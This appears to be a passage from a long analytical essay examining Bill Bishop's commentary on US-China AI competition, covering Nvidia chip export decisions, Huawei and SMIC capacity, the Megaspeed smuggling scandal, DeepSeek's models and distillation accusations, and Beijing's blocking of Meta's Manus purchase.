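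Trump officials then turned Nvidia down, an outcome Bishop put in the title of his 3 November 2025 issue, *Xi at APEC; US-China deal; Rare earths; Nvidia thwarted by Trump officials*. Three days later The Information reported that the US government would block Nvidia's scaled-back chip, a headline collected in the Hoover Institution's *The Trade War Couldn’t Change China’s Economy*. With Beijing also restricting purchases, Huang said he had no plans to ship anything, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says No Plan to Ship Chips to China Amid Standoff* (2025).

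In December Trump approved the H200 instead, in return for 25 percent of the sales. The H200 is older than Blackwell but much more powerful than the H20. It performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. Lutnick admitted that Trump and Huang had settled it between themselves.

The White House said each chip would pass through the United States for a "security inspection" on its way from Taiwan to China. Bishop thought this was a charade. American law forbids taxes on exports, but the government could collect the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips entered the country. He warned that "the more paranoid parts of the PRC system" might suspect the inspectors of adding backdoors or tracking devices, and that China might buy fewer chips if the National Security Agency inspected them. Reuters had reported in August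 that American authorities were hiding trackers in some shipments, so the suspicion would have had some basis.

Beijing again held back on Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026. The Information published *China Tells Tech Companies to Halt Nvidia H200 Chip Orders*, and a report followed within days that the government would allow purchases only in special circumstances. Bishop called it the "will they or won't they" saga in *CCDI; H200s; US-China; Zhong Caiwen; Short newsletter today* (2026). In late May Nvidia still could not sell the H200 in China, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang to Join Board of Beijing's Tsinghua University* (2026), and Huang said his company had "evacuated" the market.

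No public report shows that Washington has approved a modified Blackwell. As late as November 2026, White House officials said that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained off-limits, according to Davis (2026), *Trump Backs Limited AI Chip Sales to China Despite Security Concerns*, which summarizes a Wired article. The test Bishop described has therefore never taken place, and the H200 is only a rough substitute for it.

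The H200 episode does favour Bishop. Beijing limited purchases of the chip for months, although it was far better than the H20 and the limits did China's own companies some harm. If the refusals were a ploy, they had not worked by the following November. But a government holding out for Blackwell would also have turned down the H200, so the episode is consistent with both explanations. Bishop's "binary" left out the actual outcome, in which each government blocked the sales the other might have allowed.

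It is also hard to read much into the refusals, because Chinese companies were using large numbers of Nvidia chips that they had not bought openly. Refusing the H200 was therefore less of a sacrifice than it looked.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

How soon China can do without Nvidia depends on its chip factories, and Bishop has been more careful about this than about the politics. In August 2025 he left open whether SMIC's 7-nanometre chips would be good enough. In the September issue he wrote that the better Nvidia chips were beyond anything Chinese firms could produce "for many years". According to TBPN Digest, he said Beijing was pressing AI companies to use Huawei's Ascend chips and would accept slower progress for a while to become self-sufficient.

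Chinese regulators were more confident. They called in Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and the chip designer Cambricon that summer and concluded, according to the Financial Times, that Chinese processors had matched or passed the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed China to buy. This is believable for raw computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 12,500, five times the H20's but noticeably below the H200's. However, the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster, and it runs Nvidia's CUDA software, which most Chinese developers already know.

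Quantity is the bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some private analysts put the number several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled processors that TSMC made before the supply stopped. Even so, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall over the next two years as Nvidia grew faster.

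More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". According to the introduction to Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese AI companies, had more money than computing power to spend it on. Companies would hardly be short of computing power if Huawei and SMIC could supply enough chips.

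So nineteen months after Xi's instruction, China still depended heavily on Nvidia. This doesn't contradict Bishop, who said that sales would not *keep* China dependent. But his argument assumes a level of chipmaking that Chinese factories have not yet reached, and he has not said when they will.

### The Megaspeed affair

A public scandal exposed much of that hidden supply in November 2026. Grunewald writes that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, had spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. American investigators also suspected it of smuggling chips into China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

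A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without breaking the American rules, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Washington had chosen this system deliberately. Smuggling, however, was always illegal, and Nvidia had spent years denying that there was any evidence of it. In December 2025 the company dismissed a report of "phantom data centers" that smugglers had set up and then taken apart. A year later its denials were much harder to maintain. Besides the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts by Nanos and colleagues, Leong refers to a $7.5 billion gap in the chip trail that points to intermediaries other than Megaspeed.

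These are the loopholes Bishop had complained about. In September 2025 he thought they were unlikely to be closed, and they stayed open for a year. The Commerce Department acted within days of the scandal. On 16 November it issued a rule requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its entity list, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

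According to Davis's summary, Trump still defended limited sales, arguing that they keep Beijing dependent on American technology. Bishop had called that argument a fantasy fifteen months earlier. The new rules may test Bishop's view harder than the H200 did. If Chinese companies lose the computing power they rent abroad, Beijing will have to choose between buying whatever Nvidia can legally sell and making do with Huawei.

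Huang resigned on 12 November over his ties to a Megaspeed executive. Five days later, the board ruled out his return and set up a committee on national security and export controls, Tao and Chi (2026) reported in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. On 23 November, the board voted unanimously to take him back. The directors said they were confident, after hearing from the US government, that he posed no national security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

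On 10 November, two days before the resignation, Bishop wrote that it would be "very bad for Nvidia and the US" if Huang had to step down. Thompson, who disagrees with Bishop about the chip ban, also hoped Huang would keep his job. Bishop advised the board "to say they are halting all", but the free preview ends there. The missing words could be sales to China, which would have meant giving up the market Huang had spent years lobbying to keep, or sales to middlemen such as Megaspeed, which would have left him free to continue lobbying for it.

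## DeepSeek and his view of the AI rivalry

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before answering it. A few weeks earlier it had released V3, which answers directly. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* rated the two models level with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o at a small fraction of the price. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, and the company said V3 cost less than $6 million to train.

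A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 18 percent, erasing $589 billion of its market value. Investors had begun to doubt that American export controls were working and that American companies needed to spend so many billions on AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China’s DeepSeek impresses. But is a ‘fast follow’ good enough in AI?* (2025). Nvidia might sell fewer chips if developers could build good models with fewer of them. People called it a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shook Americans' belief in their technological lead. *Another Sputnik Moment* (Gave, 2025), a note to investors, used the phrase that same day.

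### What he wrote on the day of the crash

Bishop covered the crash within hours in *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call* (2025). He thought the reaction looked "overblown", but he told readers not to rely on him for investment advice and also wondered whether a Chinese company had just popped the American AI bubble. The bubble did not pop, and Nvidia's sales have kept growing. A year later, Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*.

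He also thought DeepSeek's "world class engineers" had made some very good innovations. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also credited the company, writing in a message quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek of organised campaigns to extract reasoning abilities from American models for R1 and V3. If they are right, some of R1's ability came from its American competitors. But copying another model's answers doesn't explain V3's low training cost, which was what had frightened investors.

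Bishop wrote that DeepSeek had spent "a lot more" than the roughly $6 million people were quoting. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 supports his claim. Its engineers calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. They stated that this covered only the official training run, not their earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips.

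Bishop quoted a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told Premier Li Qiang on 20 January that American chip restrictions were still a bottleneck. Later events suggest Liang meant it, though a founder may exaggerate his difficulties to a premier to get help. DeepSeek did not release its next major model, V4, until April 2026. The Chinese news site 36Kr, in a report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, attributed the delay partly to moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Bishop returned to the point in his issue of 26 June 2025, whose title included "DeepSeek needs Nvidia", according to Personal Learnings' *Sinocism*, an index of his issues.

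He called the decision to release the models openly "a brilliant move" and expected it to further divide the United States and its close friends from the rest of the world, especially the Global South, over AI. The move helped Chinese AI as a whole. Foreign users took up Chinese models despite their built-in censorship, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), and Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, found that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominated open models by July 2026. DeepSeek itself gained less. When it released V4, its Chinese rivals Moonshot and Zhipu already had models that scored about as well and cost less, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

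Nvidia had responded to the crash by pointing out that models like R1 need large numbers of its chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. A model that reasons at length produces far more text per question than one that answers at once, so each use takes more computing power. Bishop therefore expected DeepSeek's success to increase demand for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. He considered it the best inference chip available and wrote that he "would not be surprised" if the Trump administration banned its export to China.

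The administration did so on 9 April, ten weeks later, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which mistakenly calls the chip the H200. Bishop had named the right chip and the right measure, though DeepSeek may not have been the reason. Nvidia told shareholders that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration reversed the ban in July because, according to Rhodium Group, it believed that staying out of China would hand the market to Huawei.

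### What DeepSeek proved about the controls

In the same issue, Bishop asked whether the export controls had failed, as "industry and others" were arguing, or had "not been stringent enough", as people with a national security background were telling him. He called it an interesting debate to watch and did not take a side.

John Villasenor argued against the controls for the Brookings Institution that week, saying DeepSeek showed their limits because engineers short of chips had learned to get more out of the ones they had. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang replied in ChinaTalk that it was too early to call the controls a failure, since real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023. DeepSeek had trained its models on the H800, which Nvidia designed to get around the October 2022 rules. For DeepSeek's purposes, it was about as good as the H100 that American companies used.

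Heim and Huang have the stronger argument on timing. DeepSeek trained on chips it could buy legally until late 2023, which shows that the 2022 rules were badly drawn but is not evidence about the later rules that stopped the sales. Villasenor's point about efficiency still holds, but efficiency helps the United States too. DeepSeek had published its methods, so a company with ten times as many chips can use them on all of its chips. Bishop noted that Meta was already setting up "war rooms" to copy the methods.

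A later essay in Lawfare makes an argument that is harder to answer: tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state for scarce resources, and so more willing to follow its priorities. DeepSeek's recent history fits this argument. By May 2026 China's state chip fund was negotiating to lead a $45 billion financing round for the company, according to a Chinese report summarized in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

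Bishop has since leaned towards stricter controls without quite saying so. He complained of loopholes in September 2025, and in February 2026 he told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that "it is not a clean set of controls by any means". He came closest to choosing in *August trade data; Capital boost for state financial firms* (8 September 2026). After quoting American officials on the Chinese threat, he asked "how does the Trump Administration not do more" about distillation and remote access to high-end chips. This could be a recommendation, or only a prediction of what Washington would feel obliged to do, but someone who thought the controls had failed in principle would be unlikely to put it that way.

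### Huawei chips and American models

In the February interview, Bishop also said that China could make decent chips for inference but not the ones it needed for training. He mentioned a report that DeepSeek was training its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "which they're not supposed to have". He expected the model within about nine days, but it took more than two months.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend processors, rose 10 percent in Hong Kong. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the model, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote instead that DeepSeek had optimized V4 for inference on Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, and that American officials said it had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell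 chips. DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 paper but not for V4. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a later Reuters report that Ascend chips were used for some of the training.

DeepSeek most likely used both. If it had trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, it would have had good reason to publish the details, because Beijing badly wants that result. Using both fits Bishop's distinction and shows movement in the direction he predicted. Six days before DeepSeek announced its move to Huawei, Jensen Huang warned that such a shift would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States, according to the South China Morning Post.

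American labs also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which involves putting large numbers of questions to a strong model and training another model on its answers. Bishop and Andrew Sharp discussed the suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models on Sharp China in January 2025, and Bishop returned to the subject in *DeepSeek distilling Open AI?* (13 February 2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" against its Claude models. Interconnects AI's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's post. In April, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

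On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further in an advisory that Bishop quoted at length. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said the companies had taken "billions of tokens" (fragments of words), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

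It is uncertain how much this helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny addition. But a small amount of good data can help a lot. DeepSeek's engineers used about 800,000 examples generated with R1 to teach much smaller models to reason. We therefore can't tell from the quantity alone whether distillation is central to the Chinese effort or a useful extra. The American labs making the accusation also sell competing products.

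Beijing replied the next day, and Bishop went through the response in *Deflation over for now; MOFCOM responds to US distillation advisory* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation "a common practice", said American labs did it to Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the charge to suppress Chinese companies. Bishop pointed out that three paragraphs in a row opened by calling the American approach a "textbook example", first of double standards, then of monopoly, then of technological hegemony. He didn't say in the free part of the issue whether he believed the American accusation. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already treated the dispute as preparation for controls on models and algorithms.

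### Beijing blocks the sale of Manus

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in June 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026), and within days China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine the deal. Beijing then barred both founders from leaving the country, the Financial Times reported in an article listed in the show notes on Play Podcasts. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence order for the parties to undo the purchase. Trivium China says the agency acted under a national security review of foreign investment that Beijing had never publicly used in this way.

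According to the notes for Sharp China, Bishop and Sharp discussed "Beijing's signal to the AI ecosystem" that week, reports that Manus had not asked for approval before it moved, and why fears of chilled innovation "may be slightly overstated". That last point seems right for founders who never planned to leave China, but it is less convincing for those who want foreign investors, since moving to Singapore no longer puts a company out of Beijing's reach.

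The case is better evidence that the two countries' AI industries are separating than most of what Bishop cites, because Beijing broke an actual tie between them. It also fits his belief that the Party's wishes outrank companies'. In October 2026, he and Sharp discussed proposed Chinese export controls on AI-related goods or technology, according to the episode list on Bishop's site.

### The point of no return

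After the Politburo study session of April 2025, Bishop wrote in Sinocism that the United States and China had reached "the point of no return in building bifurcated AI systems", however much Washington might relax its controls. He based this on Xi's instruction to build independent hardware and software, which he thought many Americans dismissed too quickly. He made the same complaint a month later in the title of an issue that Personal Learnings lists, where he contrasted Xi with Nvidia's chief executive, who wanted China to build its AI on American technology. Bishop still considered the split irreversible in September 2026, when he recommended an article by Ryan Hass, a former Obama official. Hass argued that Chinese leaders were using a calm period with Washington to gain time for self-reliance.

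This is a warning against complacency, and the record mostly supports it. Xi told the country to develop its own high-end chips and software. Since then, Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips, reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei and ordered Meta to give up Manus.

But "bifurcated" is a much stronger word, and it fits some layers of AI better than others. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that China imported a record $135 billion of semiconductors in the first quarter of 2026, and treats this as a sign of continued reliance on foreign advanced chips. The total covers all kinds of chips from all countries, so it doesn't measure dependence on Nvidia. Models are even more entangled. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, and Americans can download Chinese models for free. If Washington and Beijing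 are both right about distillation, each country's AI is trained partly on the other's.

Bishop could reply that a point of no return concerns where the two countries are heading, and that Xi wants to end today's dependence. That is fair, and Bishop has said that bulk Chinese orders for a modified Blackwell chip would count against his view. Washington has not approved that chip, so this test has not happened yet. Continued distillation or rental of chips abroad is weaker evidence against him, because Chinese companies could do both while China builds its own system.

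### Deployment and the language of a race

Bishop thinks the two governments want somewhat different things from AI. He told TBPN that Chinese officials are less focused on "getting to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work) than on putting AI to use everywhere, as AI Plus requires. His examples were apps such as WeChat and a boom in medical advice services. He called this "a much more pragmatic and practical approach", even if Chinese models were weaker. He also thought the government could press companies to lay off fewer workers than AI would otherwise replace. According to ETO, a Hangzhou court has since ruled that employers must offer retraining, reassignment and compensation before such layoffs.

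This may describe officials better than developers. Liang has said openly that DeepSeek is aiming for AGI. Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts insisted "for a long time" that China's government and labs don't take AGI seriously, which suggests that this view has become less secure.

Bishop seems to avoid calling the contest a race. In the interview he spoke of China needing to stay competitive in "the AI game". But he quotes officials who think in terms of winning, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China pulls ahead. Bishop used the remark to judge what Washington might do next and did not comment on whether it was true.

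Others object to this way of thinking. In a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Daniel Remler argues that policymakers should measure how dangerous Chinese systems are in themselves instead of asking who is ahead. His objection is compatible with a hard line on China. The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to jointly slow development of the most advanced AI so that people have time to learn how to control it. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke fears both sides are "racing in the dark toward a cliff", and adds that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any model in the past year.

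Derek Thompson examines the argument that usually defeats such proposals: America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He complains that people who say China won't slow down often admit they know little about the country. Bishop's work gives reasons both to doubt and to accept their claim. If Beijing cares most about using AI in clinics and factories, it has less to lose from a limit on the largest models. But if Xi is as determined to escape American control as Bishop believes, he will be suspicious of any limit that leaves the United States in the lead.

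Bishop wants US–China talks on AI but expects little from them. "Dialogue is needed", he wrote in Sinocism on 9 September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He put much of the blame for the poor prospects on Washington, which he thought had no coherent approach to regulation and no officials with the authority to devise one. That confusion also helped Beijing present itself as the more responsible power. At most, he hoped Trump and Xi would each assign competent people to the job, and he named Huang Ru of the NDRC as someone he wanted on the Chinese side.
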